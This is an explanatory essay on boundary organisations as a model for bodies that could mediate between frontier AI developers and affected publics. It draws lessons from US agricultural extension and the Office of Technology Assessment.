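# Institutions that can mediate between AI developers and affected publics

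## Bodies that mediate between experts and the public, and how to judge them

A boundary organisation works between two groups, such as scientists and legislators, and answers to both. Examples include farm advisory services that link university researchers with growers, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports to governments on climate science. David Guston, a US political scientist, introduced the term in the late 1990s. Other scholars have since used it to study how expert knowledge gets into public decisions and why it often fails to.

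Artificial intelligence has a gap of this kind, and little bridges it. A few companies train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These developers know what their models can do and what went wrong in testing, and decide what to release and with which safeguards. Their decisions change the lives of people who have no part in them, such as an illustrator who loses commissions or the parents of a child who confides in a chatbot. These affected publics may not be customers, so they often cannot protest by taking their business elsewhere. They can write to a legislator or answer a survey, but few can reach the people who make the decisions.

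Polls suggest that the public wants a say in AI development. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reports a September 2026 survey of 1,502 registered US voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development, and half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The survey's sponsor had a stake in the result. It was Who Decides, a new nonprofit whose co-founder Alex Bores helped write New York's frontier AI safety law. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that an industry-funded group had spent more than $7.6 million to keep Bores out of Congress. But an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October found that an even higher share, 64%, think AI is developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans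 think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Voters in the September survey also ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. If many people want a say but few consider AI a top issue, a body that waits for the public to come to it will mostly hear from people with unusually strong views or a commercial interest.

### Boundary work and boundary objects

The theory of boundary organisations began with the question of what separates science from everything else. Philosophers had looked for a method or standard of proof unique to science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, treated the separation as a practical problem for scientists, who have to draw the line themselves. Drawing it brings them authority and careers, lets them deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and keeps politicians out of their research. Gieryn called drawing this line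 boundary work.

If people draw the line between the technical and the political, they can also move it. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) summarises research on regulatory agencies and their scientific advisers, which found that blurring this line can produce better policy than the strict separation many advisers recommend. Guston also warns that when the line is flexible, researchers may adopt the habits of politics without noticing, or politicians the habits of science, and then neither group does its own job well. Something therefore has to keep the boundary stable while the two groups work across it.

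A shared object can mediate between experts and the public. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, a sugar heiress and amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908. Its first director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how environments limit the range of species. He needed thousands of well-documented animals and depended on hobby collectors, trappers and farmers to get them. Most had no interest in his theories. The collectors liked camping and wanted to preserve Californian nature, and the farmers had to be persuaded or bribed to hand over specimens intact.

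A set of things that each group could use in its own way held this together. Collectors and conservationists made maps of California showing campsites and trails. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to show ecological "life zones". Star and Griesemer call such a thing a boundary object: it is flexible enough to adapt to each group's needs and robust enough to stay recognisably the same thing for all of them. They list four types. A repository is an ordered collection from which everyone can take what they need, like the museum itself. An ideal type is a deliberately vague description, such as the concept of a species. Coincident boundaries are objects with the same outline but different contents, like the maps. The last type is the standardised form. Grinnell's collectors filled one in for every animal, so that specimens from many collectors became comparable data.

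Grinnell's rules covered how to collect but not why. A collector could follow them without knowing or believing any evolutionary theory, and Star and Griesemer conclude that people can cooperate without consensus. That is encouraging for any body that has to serve parties who disagree about a technology. But both sides can use a shared object that only one of them designed. Grinnell, not the collectors, wrote the form, and he wrote it to suit his own research. Star and Griesemer also concede that their history covers the director and the patron in far more detail than the amateurs.

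### The principal-agent problem and Guston's three criteria

Guston added an organisation to the objects, drawing on economics. In a principal-agent problem, one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who knows more about the work, so the principal cannot properly check its quality. Before the work starts, the principal may pick a bad agent, which economists call adverse selection. Once it starts, the agent may shirk or cheat unobserved, which they call moral hazard. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000), Guston's essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, illustrates both with textbook cases from insurance. The people keenest to buy health insurance are those most likely to need it, and they know more about their health than the insurer does. Fire insurance gives an owner a reason to burn the building down. Insurers respond with monitoring, such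 as medical examinations and arson investigations, and with incentives, such as discounts for installing sprinklers.

Legislators who fund research are in the insurer's position. According to Guston, the US government dealt with this mainly through trust for about three decades after the Second World War. It assumed that scientists would police their own honesty and that basic research would lead to useful products more or less automatically. Around 1980, after cases of scientific misconduct and a period of poor economic performance, Congress lost confidence in both assumptions and began to use monitoring and incentives instead. One result was an office, now the Office of Research Integrity, that oversees how universities handle allegations of misconduct. The office also reassures politicians about scientists' conduct, which protects scientists from direct political interference.

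Guston generalised from offices like this one. A boundary organisation, in his definition, meets three criteria:

1. It helps to create objects that both sides can use, each for its own purposes.
2. People from both sides take part in its work, together with professionals whose job is to mediate.
3. It has dual accountability, that is, separate lines of answerability to each of the two sides.

Guston's main example in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (1999) is the technology transfer office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Laws passed in 1980 and 1986 had moved intellectual property rights from the government to research institutions and individual researchers, in the hope of getting more inventions out of the laboratory. The office helps NIH scientists patent their inventions and find companies to license them.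 It employs lawyers and specialists in marketing and licensing alongside scientists, so mediation is a professional job rather than a side task for researchers. The patents and licences are the shared objects, which politicians count as evidence that research money benefits the economy and scientists value for the royalties that add to their laboratory budgets and personal incomes. Guston argues that the office keeps the boundary between politics and science stable because it succeeds as an agent for both politicians and scientists.

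Dual accountability matters most here. A body that answers to one master tends towards capture, meaning that it comes to serve one side or one powerful group instead of all those it was set up to serve. A body that answers to two loses the money or cooperation of one if it favours the other. This protection works only while each side can withhold something the body needs. The NIH case easily meets that condition, because Congress controls budgets and the scientists control the inventions. An important limit of the case is that no patient or taxpayer takes part. The "nonscientists" in the office are lawyers and licensing experts, and the measure of success, commercial output, suits officials and inventors. Guston considers this idea of productivity too narrow and calls for bodies that would serve wider social goals, possibly through means such as consensus conferences and citizens' panels.

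### Four tests

A body can satisfy Guston's definition and still produce reports that nobody uses. Scholars usually judge how well a body works by three tests that came out of research on farming, fisheries, water and climate forecasting. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines them most fully.

Credibility is whether users believe the body's technical claims are sound. Most users cannot check the claims themselves, so they judge them by who took part, whether interested parties could have swayed the result, and whether the body has been right before.

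A body's work is salient if it bears on a decision someone has to make and arrives in time to affect it. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will start, so a forecast of the season's total rainfall is of limited help. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific report that governments mostly ignored because it addressed questions they had not been asking.

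Legitimacy is whether those affected regard the process as fair and respectful of their interests. Even an accurate and timely report can lack it. People look at who took part, who chose the participants and whose concerns were on the agenda.

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all judgements, and people on different sides of a boundary make them differently. A state geological survey's study of an aquifer may be credible to state officials, who know that the survey employs the best geologists around and that peers reviewed the work. Local landowners may dismiss the same study on the grounds that the geologists don't know local conditions. A body therefore needs to be sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate to every audience at once. The central claim of *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article from the same line of research, is that efforts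 to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise all three together.

That is hard, because a step that raises one may lower another. Suppose hydrologists are building a computer model of a shrinking aquifer. If farmers choose the questions, the model will be more salient because it will address decisions they face. But an official in the state capital may suspect that the people who pump the water have shaped the findings, which makes the model less credible. If the hydrologists work alone, their colleagues will trust the result, but it may answer questions no farmer has, and the farmers will say that nobody consulted them.

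Cash and colleagues found an arrangement in southwest Nebraska that eases the conflict by dividing the labour. Farmers and water managers choose the questions, such as what would happen if pumping were capped or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists then build the model under their own peer review, and local technicians supply well readings. Two brokers connect these groups: the manager of the local water district, who answers to voters and state agencies; and an agricultural adviser, who answers to a county committee and the state university. Water districts in Texas had no such links. By the late 1990s, their managers wanted to limit pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade the people who had elected them.

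The three tests are based on case studies, a literature review and workshops with practitioners. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist but don't say where they lie, and they admit that they have no formula for balancing the three. After any failure, an analyst can therefore conclude in hindsight that the body must have scored too low on one of the tests. This makes the tests more useful as a checklist than for predicting which bodies will succeed.

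The first three tests also leave out time. A body may do well on all three in one year and lose its budget the next, as the US Office of Technology Assessment did when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The fourth test, durability, is whether a body keeps its mandate, money and independence when governments or funders change. Credibility partly depends on durability, because a body needs years to build the record of correct answers by which outsiders judge it. But durability can also conflict with legitimacy, because the easiest way to survive is to please whoever provides the money, and a body that survives this way loses its independence.

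### Criticisms of the concept

The most common complaint is that the boundary metaphor assumes two worlds separated by a line. In *Boundary Organizations*, a paper drafted from a workshop of scholars and practitioners, Miller (2006) prefers to speak of a borderland, and notes that in some institutions, such as the nineteenth-century asylum, science and policy worked as a single agency with no boundary to manage. Miller also draws on Sheila Jasanoff's research on US regulators, which found that officials and scientists often settled technical and political questions together, then worked hard to make it look as if they had kept them apart. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, a critique from the field of international relations, finds that the metaphor fits poorly with how scientists, policy makers and stakeholders mix around international organisations. It adds that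 politics is more likely to colonise science than the reverse. Guston had granted part of this in 2001, when he wrote that no unbridgeable chasm divides science from the rest and that science contains values even before politicians get involved. The criticism weakens careless uses of the idea more than it weakens his own. Dual accountability survives it, because two groups can mix constantly and still have separate powers to punish a body that neglects them.

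Miller also objects that the theory of boundary organisations was built on US cases. US political culture insists on keeping science and politics free of each other's influence, which leaves little room for organisations that work between them, so the theory portrays these organisations as precarious and tightly constrained. In international settings, science and politics are further apart, and a mediator has a wider gap to bridge and more room to experiment. A design that suits Washington may therefore be needlessly cautious elsewhere, and some of the fragility described in the literature may be specific to the US.

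Selection bias is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy these bodies. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the workshop on boundary organizations in environmental policy and science*, concluded that the concept was useful after looking at five candidate organisations, all then in operation. A study of surviving bodies cannot show that dual accountability helped them survive, because the sample leaves out bodies that had it and closed. Cash and colleagues offer contrasting cases from Texas and southern Africa, where a mediator was absent or weak. These cases show that having a mediator helps, but not which features distinguish a good one from a bad one.

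Even the five did not always meet the criteria. The International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, which turns climate models into forecasts for farmers and fishing communities, had a committee of scientists to check its models for accuracy but, Miller points out, no committee of users to check whether the forecasts were useful. Miller regards this as a common pattern. Donors can use funding and scientists can use peer review to hold an organisation to account, but the people it is supposed to benefit often have no way to do so.

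### How the AI case differs

The theory developed around publicly funded science, where Congress could attach conditions to research because it was paying for it. The public has not hired AI developers and has no fee to withhold, so it faces the knowledge gap of the principal-agent problem without the delegation that would give it some leverage. A developer's principals, in the economic sense, are its investors and, more loosely, its customers. A developer also has stronger reasons than a university scientist to guard the boundary. Like Gieryn's scientists, it protects its authority and autonomy, but it also has trade secrets to protect, and may refuse to show a mediator the test results the mediator needs.

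The nearest precedent among the early cases is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund jointly to support and review research on air pollution. Guston credits it with work that was both technically acceptable and politically viable. Private industry can therefore be one party to a boundary organisation, but in this case the other party was a federal regulator with its own budget and legal powers over the industry's product. People affected by AI could in principle rely on government in the same way, but many think it is not doing enough. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 68% of respondents, and 58% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

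A body that serves a public is harder to hold to account than one that serves a regulator or legislature. A legislature has members, committees and staff who can receive a report and question the people who wrote it, and it can vote to close a body that disappoints it. A public can do none of this until someone organises it, and whoever does so also decides who speaks for it. Cash and colleagues describe a climate forecasting centre in the Pacific islands that had to satisfy local water managers because they could stop working with it. Illustrators and parents have no such leverage over a body that a developer has set up, because it can carry on without them. Unless someone acting for the public can vote on its budget or dismiss the people who run it, a body between a developer and the public will in practice answer to the developer.

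## Agricultural extension and its local agents

Agricultural extension brings farming research to farmers and takes their problems back to researchers. In the United States, a federal agency, state universities and county offices jointly run the Cooperative Extension System. Its best-known employees are county agents, who usually work for the state university but live among the farmers they advise. Extension does better on durability than on the other three tests. Congress set up the system in 1914, and it still has offices in every state.

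An 1862 act gave US states federal land to fund colleges of agriculture and engineering, known as land-grant colleges, and an 1890 act led to a separate group of Black colleges. Meanwhile, farmers were organising themselves. *Agricultural Extension for Small Farmers* (Stavis, 1979) describes the early extension groups as networks through which farmers learned what their most successful neighbours were doing, since there was little agricultural science to pass on. Farmers largely paid for these groups, and agents submitted their work plans to a farmers' committee. Almost all American agents came from local farm families and had trained at a land-grant college, so they knew both the farms and the science. When researchers later had more to teach, they taught it through a system that farmers already partly controlled.

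### Who pays and who can stop paying

According to the National Research Council's *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1996), some states and counties hired agents before Congress acted, but large states with few people needed help to start. Congress provided that help in the *Smith-Lever Act* (1914). The act, since amended, funds the teaching of "useful and practical information" about farming and home economics to people who do not attend the colleges.

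Most federal extension money comes with two conditions. The state must match its grant dollar for dollar, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) must approve each college's plan of work before it pays. A formula based mainly on rural and farm population sets the size of each state's grant. If a state is entitled to $5 million but provides only $4 million of its own, USDA pays $4 million and offers the remaining $1 million to states that have met their match. The state saves $1 million, but its extension service gets $2 million less than it would have with a full match. Colleges may not spend the grants on buildings, land or campus teaching, so a university cannot use them for these purposes.

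The federal share of extension funding fell from 42% to 29% in the 20 years to 1995, the National Research Council reports, and states, counties and private sources paid the rest. Local offices can depend heavily on county money. In Kansas, it makes up about 80% of the average county extension council's budget, according to K-State Research and Extension's *Extension Districts In Kansas FAQ*, and the counties decide how much to give.

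Suppose a corn grower wants to know whether she can stop irrigating a week early without losing yield. She asks the county agent, who first checks the university's published guides. If they don't cover her soil, the agent calls a specialist, a university scientist who covers one subject for the whole state. The specialist may know of a suitable trial. If not, a research station can plant one, with plots that differ only in when watering stops. After a season or more, the specialist compares the yields, and the agent works out what they mean for local soils and wells. The agent may then persuade a farmer to try the new date on part of a field and invite the neighbours to look. Jones (2013), a Nebraska extension educator, found in *Boundary Organizations: a New Framework for Understanding Agricultural Extension Work* that demonstrations and field tours were the state service's most common way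 of teaching about water use on farms.

Each party to this exchange can withhold something the agent needs:

| Party | What it provides | What it can do if the agent fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Questions, land for trials, votes in county elections | Stop cooperating, or vote out the officials who fund the agent |
| County government | Part of the local office's budget | Cut its contribution |
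| State university | Employment, specialists, research | Dismiss or reassign the agent |
| State legislature | Matching money | Cut the match, which can also cost the state federal money |
| USDA and Congress | Federal grants | Reject the plan of work, or cut the grants |

An agent risks losing county funding by ignoring local farmers, and risks losing the job by giving advice that the university's scientists reject. Farmers cannot dismiss the agent, but they can vote against the officials who set the agent's budget.

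### Cash's study of the High Plains

Guston's theory implies that a body with this kind of accountability should help usable knowledge pass between science and policy. Cash (2001), in *'In order to aid in diffusing useful and practical information...'*, made a first test of this idea on the High Plains Aquifer. The aquifer lies beneath eight states, and irrigation lowered it by as much as half in some areas between 1940 and 1995. Cash compared Kansas, Nebraska and Texas, where farmers draw on the aquifer under different local institutions.

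Cash concluded that boundary organisations had been instrumental in creating and maintaining a joint system of research and decision-making about depletion. An earlier paper with the same title, Cash (2000), lists six functions that they performed. The groundwater model in southwest Nebraska, which Cash and colleagues describe, illustrates them:

1. They helped to negotiate the boundary between science and decision-making, by keeping the choice of questions separate from the modelling.
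2. They provided accountability on both sides.
3. They transferred information, in both directions.
4. They coordinated its production. University researchers standardised data from across the state, so that readings from different districts could go into one model.
5. They let each level of government do what it did best. Federal geologists knew how the local groundwater related to the rest of the aquifer, and district technicians knew the wells.
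6. They encouraged adaptive management, which means revising rules as results come in. The Nebraska collaboration began in the 1970s and brought in new participants when issues such as water quality or hog farming came up.

Cash's main addition to the theory was the link between levels of government. Guston had concentrated on the boundary between scientists and politicians, but groundwater management also involves boundaries between counties, states and the federal government. A district that pumps less gains little if its neighbours pump more. Readings from local wells cannot show the state of the whole aquifer, and landowners may distrust a state study. An agent who knows the landowners and has colleagues at the university can help combine the local readings and the state's findings in one model.

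The comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to extension. Texas also has county agents, so their presence alone does not explain it, but Texas water districts lacked Nebraska's links to researchers. Texas law has also long given landowners more freedom to pump, which would have made limits harder to impose even with a good broker.

Good evidence also does not guarantee that anyone will save water. *Structural impediments to sustainable groundwater management in the High Plains Aquifer* examines western Kansas, where depletion has continued despite at least 40 years of attention from citizens and governments, and projects that the aquifer there will be 70% depleted by 2070. It argues that depletion continues because management has become more local while the crops grown with the water sell on world markets, so no local body controls the demand. Stephenson, an agricultural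 economist, notes that the legal and policy literature puts much of the blame on local water districts, which it generally portrays as resisting even elementary controls. Local voters choose the people who run these districts, and many of those voters depend on pumping water for their income. A mediator that answers to current users has little reason to protect future users, even if its model is good.

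### The return on public spending

Economists have tried to measure what extension achieves. They usually collect many years of data on farm output and on inputs such as land, labour and machinery, and calculate productivity, or how much farms produce from a given set of inputs. A statistical model then separates the effect of extension spending from the effects of research, schooling and other factors, and estimates the extra output from one more dollar of extension. The rate of return is the interest rate at which that extra output, spread over the following years, would just repay the dollar.

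Estimates of the return on agricultural extension vary widely. In the National Research Council's review, Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson's 1993 estimate is about 20% a year, lower than for agricultural research. Studies from the 1970s and early 1980s, some by the same two economists, found returns of 82% to 110%, and a 1992 study implied about 100%.

The higher figures are doubtful. A return of 100% a year, compounded for 20 years, would turn $1 million into about $1 trillion, so it cannot describe large sums over long periods. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Better-educated farmers are more likely both to contact extension and to adopt new methods, and a state whose farms are thriving can afford more agents. If a model leaves out advice from seed and chemical companies, its estimate for extension may include the effects of that advice. The estimates also measure farm productivity,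 which omits costs to other people, such as polluted rivers or lost jobs.

The studies also leave out some benefits. The National Research Council points out that none of those it reviewed counted extension's nutrition teaching or youth clubs. The 20% estimate would still justify the spending, and it requires less faith in the models than a return of 100%. But no estimate for the farm economy as a whole shows who received the benefit.

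### Larger farms got more of the agents' time

The National Academies' *Structural Implications of Technology Transfer and Adoption* describes a survey of Wisconsin dairy farmers published in 2000. In the previous year, extension agents had visited 62% of farms with more than 200 cows but only 14% of those with fewer than 50. The gap in reading extension publications was much smaller, at 90% against 79%. An agent can send a leaflet to everyone, but each farm visit takes time that could be spent on other farms.

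Some of this gap reflects demand, because large farms ask for more help. But while operators with more than 200 cows were less than twice as likely as those with the smallest herds to have called or spoken to an agent, they were more than four times as likely to have had a visit. Agents had a professional reason to favour large farms, because they traditionally spread new methods by demonstrating them on farms that others admired, and those farms were generally larger.

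The way agents learn what farmers need can reinforce the pattern. Jones surveyed Nebraska extension staff about how they kept their advice relevant. The 49 who replied reported collaborating with farmers and other stakeholders more often than formally assessing needs. One regularly asked about educational needs over lunch at a livestock auction, which is a quick way to learn what worries the people there but misses farmers who don't go. Jones did not survey farmers, so the results cannot show whether those outside these circles thought the advice was relevant or fair.

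Missing out on advice can lower a farmer's income as well as delay their progress. When other farms adopt a better method, output rises and prices may fall, so a farmer who could not afford the method would sell the same crop for less. The economists Richard Just and David Zilberman, whose analysis the National Academies cite, concluded that the smallest farms could end up worse off in absolute terms.

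Congress recognised part of the problem in 1955, when it added a section on disadvantaged areas to the Smith-Lever Act. Congress found that many families on small or unproductive farms could not make full use of programmes designed for viable businesses. It authorised extra money for intensive help on such farms, capped at 10% of other funding under the act.

### The Farm Bureau

The matching rule contributed to the best-known case of capture in extension. States could raise part of the match from local organisations instead of taxes, according to a legislative guide from the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service. In many counties, this organisation was a farm bureau, an association that farmers and local businesses had formed to sponsor an agent. County bureaus formed state federations, which in 1919 founded the American Farm Bureau Federation. It became the most powerful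 farm lobby in the country.

The extension service and the Farm Bureau then each had a reason to promote the other. In some states, agents recruited members for the Farm Bureau or worked from its offices, and the Farm Bureau defended extension budgets in Washington. Through their taxes, farmers who belonged to a rival organisation, or to none, helped build a lobby they had not joined. An agreement in 1921 was supposed to stop agents from recruiting, but close ties survived in several states until the 1950s, when Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson ordered an end to them.

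The political scientist Grant McConnell made the strongest case against the alliance in *The Decline of Agrarian Democracy* (1953). He argued that the alliance spoke for prosperous commercial farmers and used its influence against the Farm Security Administration, a New Deal agency that lent money to tenants and poor farmers. Congress abolished the agency in 1946. On this account, the alliance gave poor farmers less service and also helped to eliminate an agency that served them better.

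### The segregated service for Black farmers

In states with more than one land-grant college, the Smith-Lever Act let the legislature decide which college would administer the money. Southern legislatures, elected by white voters, gave control of it to white colleges. Black agents had worked from the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama since 1906, before the act passed. They continued in a separate branch under white state directors, with fewer staff and lower pay.

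The lines of accountability that protected white farmers all failed Black farmers. Most Black farmers in the South could not vote, so neither the county government nor the legislature had to answer to them. The white university did not admit their children. USDA had to approve every college's plan of work and could have refused to fund a segregated service, but it kept approving the plans for half a century.

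Formal segregation ended after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but its effects persisted. North Carolina merged its Black and white branches in 1965 but kept paying many Black agents less than white agents in the same job. In 1986, the Supreme Court held in *Bazemore v. Friday* that the state had a duty to correct such differences even though they had begun before the relevant law applied. In a 1989 survey of North Carolina farmers that the National Academies cite, white farmers still had much more frequent contact with agents than Black or Native American farmers did, and men had much more than women.

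A 1977 law gave the Black colleges their own formula grants for extension, 63 years after Smith-Lever. Bickell (2024), in *The Agricultural Cooperative Extension System*, reports that Congress gave them $72 million for fiscal 2024, compared with $325 million in the main Smith-Lever grants to the colleges founded under the 1862 act. State legislatures do not choose which colleges receive this separate allocation, but the Black colleges also need a dollar-for-dollar match from state money unless USDA waives it.

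### Hightower's critique and the replies

Jim Hightower, a campaigner who later became Texas agriculture commissioner, extended the charge of capture to the whole land-grant system in *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times* (1973). He argued that the colleges spent public money on machines and chemicals for agribusiness, while small farmers, farmworkers and rural communities got little. The title refers to work at the University of California, where researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester and bred a tomato tough enough to survive it. The machine eliminated thousands of picking jobs, and many smaller growers stopped producing tomatoes.

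One reply is that the public gained from cheaper food. The economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler had already estimated in 1970 that the harvester's benefits were large enough to compensate the displaced workers and still leave a substantial gain. But nobody compensated the workers, so their estimate answers the claim that the research was wasteful but not the claim that it was unfair.

Huffman and Evenson later found that public research and education, including extension, had been at least as important as private research and market forces in changing farm size and specialisation in livestock between 1953 and 1982. This counts against another defence of extension, that farms would have grown larger anyway because of market forces and private technology. Defenders can also point out that many innovations, such as a new seed, work as well on ten acres as on a thousand, but the time a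 farmer must spend learning to use them is a heavier burden for a small farm.

Hightower's best-known example concerns research more than county agents, and it does not show that companies directed extension's daily work. His argument about distribution is stronger. The colleges employed people to ask whether a machine worked and whether growers would adopt it, but the workers it replaced had no comparable part in the decision.

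### Money and staff in 2025 and 2026

Federal funding for extension rose from $477.4 million in fiscal 2017 to $561.7 million in fiscal 2024, according to Bickell, but fell by about 4% after inflation. The formula grants that support permanent staff lost about 8% of their real value, while competitive grants, for which universities have to apply, grew.

In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting $642 million from the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, the USDA agency that distributes extension grants, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress instead gave the agency about $1.68 billion for fiscal 2026. In April 2026, an appropriations committee proposed $1.642 billion for the following year, a cut of about 2%. ECOP Monday Minute (2026), a newsletter for extension leaders, says the committee's bill kept formula funding for land-grant universities flat and cut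 or ended several smaller research programmes.

Extension services have lost staff as their funding has fallen. The number of extension workers fell by about a fifth between 1980 and 2010. In 2025, Congress ended SNAP-Ed, a nutrition education programme for people on low incomes that many extension services delivered, and universities laid off educators whose pay had depended on it. Some Kansas counties cannot afford enough staff, so the state encourages them to form districts that share agents. This saves money, but an agent who covers several counties has less time to get to know the farmers in each.

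Private advisers have taken over some of extension's work. By 1998, 38% of farmers who used precision agriculture, which adjusts treatment to conditions within a field, relied on suppliers for advice about it, and 17% used extension. Suppliers prefer large customers. The shift to private advice could free extension to serve the farmers suppliers ignore, as the National Research Council suggested, but it also weakens extension's ties with the large farms that have helped to defend its budget. Other rural residents have not readily replaced those farms as supporters. High Country News (1996) reported that, as newcomers moved into the rural West, critics were calling agents too urban, too rural or irrelevant.

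### What made it last, and whom that favoured

Extension has survived partly because no single funder can easily close it. It withstood a fall of almost a third in the federal share over 20 years because states and counties were also paying, and the matching rule gives each state a reason to keep contributing. In 2025, SNAP-Ed educators, who depended on one federal programme, lost their jobs, while the agents' formula grants survived a proposed cut to the agency that distributes them. Extension's benefits are also easy to see, because a county official can visit a demonstration field and talk to the farmer who planted it, which is harder to do with a national research programme. For decades, a well-organised lobby also treated any threat to extension as a threat to its members.

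Stavis adds that politicians like extension because it promises to raise rural incomes without violence or much redistribution of land, and they continue to support it even when it fails to do so. Its survival for more than a century is therefore weak evidence that it has served farmers well.

The organised constituency contributed most to the capture, because it protected the service's budget and expected the service to look after its members. The need for visible benefits contributed less, by giving agents a reason to work with farmers who were already doing well. Having many funders protected extension from any one of them, but it didn't help people whom all the funders could ignore. In the segregated South, the county, the university, the legislature and USDA could all neglect a Black farmer at once.

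Removing farmers' influence would not have solved this. Stavis contrasts the American system with colonial systems in Africa and Asia, which involved farmers little and mostly promoted export crops. Some of their successors kept agents in close contact with growers. The Kenya Tea Development Authority had one agent for every 120 farmers, far more than most American counties could afford. But close contact did not ensure that agents served farmers' interests. Agencies of this type typically gave detailed instructions, bought the crop at a fairly low price and encouraged farmers to specialise in it, even where growing several crops would have been less risky.

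A more promising remedy is to give neglected groups a formal say over part of the money. The Sustainable Agriculture Research and Education programme, a federal grant scheme, does this through regional councils that include farmers, nonprofit organisations, researchers and officials. The councils set priorities and choose projects, and farmers can apply for small grants to run their own experiments. But the programme lacks the political protection of the main formula grants. For fiscal 2026, a House committee proposed cutting its funding by $8 million while keeping funding for those grants flat.

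## Parliamentary offices for technology assessment

Technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform public decisions. Several parliaments have an office for it, so that members voting on nuclear power or gene editing don't have to rely for information on the companies and agencies that promote those technologies. These offices are small, and most depend on a single budget. The first, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), produced about 750 reports and papers. Congress closed it in 1995, although even some of the people who wanted to abolish it praised its work.

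### How the US office worked

Congress created OTA in 1972 because it struggled to check what the executive branch told it. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history, quotes a senator who complained in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Congress responded to this principal-agent problem by setting up its own adviser.

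OTA's board had 12 voting members, three from each party in each chamber, so neither party could outvote the other. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years, could dismiss the director early, and decided which studies went ahead. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director (after consulting the board) could request a study. A chair could make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members, but ordinary members of Congress could not request studies themselves.

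The law also created an advisory council of ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies. The council reviewed OTA's work when the board asked it to. Emilio Daddario, who introduced the first bill for the office and became its first director, admitted in 1977 that the council was a hurried attempt to provide for public input and that its role was ill-defined.

*Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), an essay based on the archives of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), argues that the office answered to both science and politics. Formally, OTA answered only to Congress, because its advisory council could not cut its budget or dismiss its director. Scientists had informal power over OTA because it could not have done its studies without outside panellists and workshop participants, who numbered nearly 5,000 a year according to OTA's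 *The Assessment Process*.

OTA was not independent at first, despite its evenly split board. By 1977, board members had their own aides working inside the office, a newspaper columnist was alleging that Senator Edward Kennedy was taking it over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. The board then gave up its say in hiring and in choosing advisory panels for individual studies. John Gibbons, director from 1979, worked to keep the office out of party fights. By 1988, the Federation of American Scientists notes, the Associated Press was calling OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline.

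As another safeguard, OTA stopped making recommendations to Congress. Its first assessment, a 1974 report on whether equivalent drugs from different makers work equally well, had included them. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that OTA came to see this as a mistake. Later assessments set out options and their likely consequences. This made a report a boundary object, because supporters and opponents of a bill could both use it.

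OTA's reports still involved value judgements, even though they left out recommendations. Richard Sclove, a campaigner for public participation in technology policy, argued that OTA sometimes gave the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. Someone has to decide which effects to study and which options to include, and those choices favour some interests over others. Blair accepts that some readers could infer a recommendation from the way a report presented the options, though he says OTA did not intend this.

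OTA also had good access to information. The law required executive agencies to supply what OTA asked for, and the board could issue subpoenas, though it never did. When an agency was slow to hand over cost data or the results of an analysis, Blair's staff called board members, many of whom also chaired committees with their own subpoena powers, and the agency usually complied.

### The electric power study

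In the 1980s, US nuclear plants had run far over budget, transmission lines were short of capacity, and new ways of generating power were coming. A handful of electric utilities wanted more competition. The others told John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, that competition would make the industry collapse, and he had no neutral way to find out whether they were right.

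Blair ran OTA's energy programme at the time. His account of the study, together with the steps in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, shows how a request became a report:

1. **Request.** Committees informally urged OTA to look ahead at the industry. The formal question was whether the power system would fail if Congress deregulated it.
2. **Approval.** The director submitted a proposal, and the board decided whether to proceed.
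3. **Advisory panel.** OTA chose experts and stakeholders who disagreed with each other. A panel usually met two or three times and suggested other approaches, but OTA kept responsibility for the conclusions.
4. **Analysis.** Contractors analysed data, and OTA held workshops and site visits. Its own staff wrote the report, because contractors' early reports had been too technical for committees to use.
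5. **Review.** Staff and outside experts criticised the draft. After the director approved the final version, it went to the board before release.

OTA published the study in 1989 as *Electric Power Wheeling and Dealing*. It compared several ways of organising the industry and found that more competition was technically feasible if Congress introduced it carefully. Blair recalls that Dingell was particularly grateful. In 1992, Congress passed a law that made it easier for independent generators to sell power over utilities' lines.

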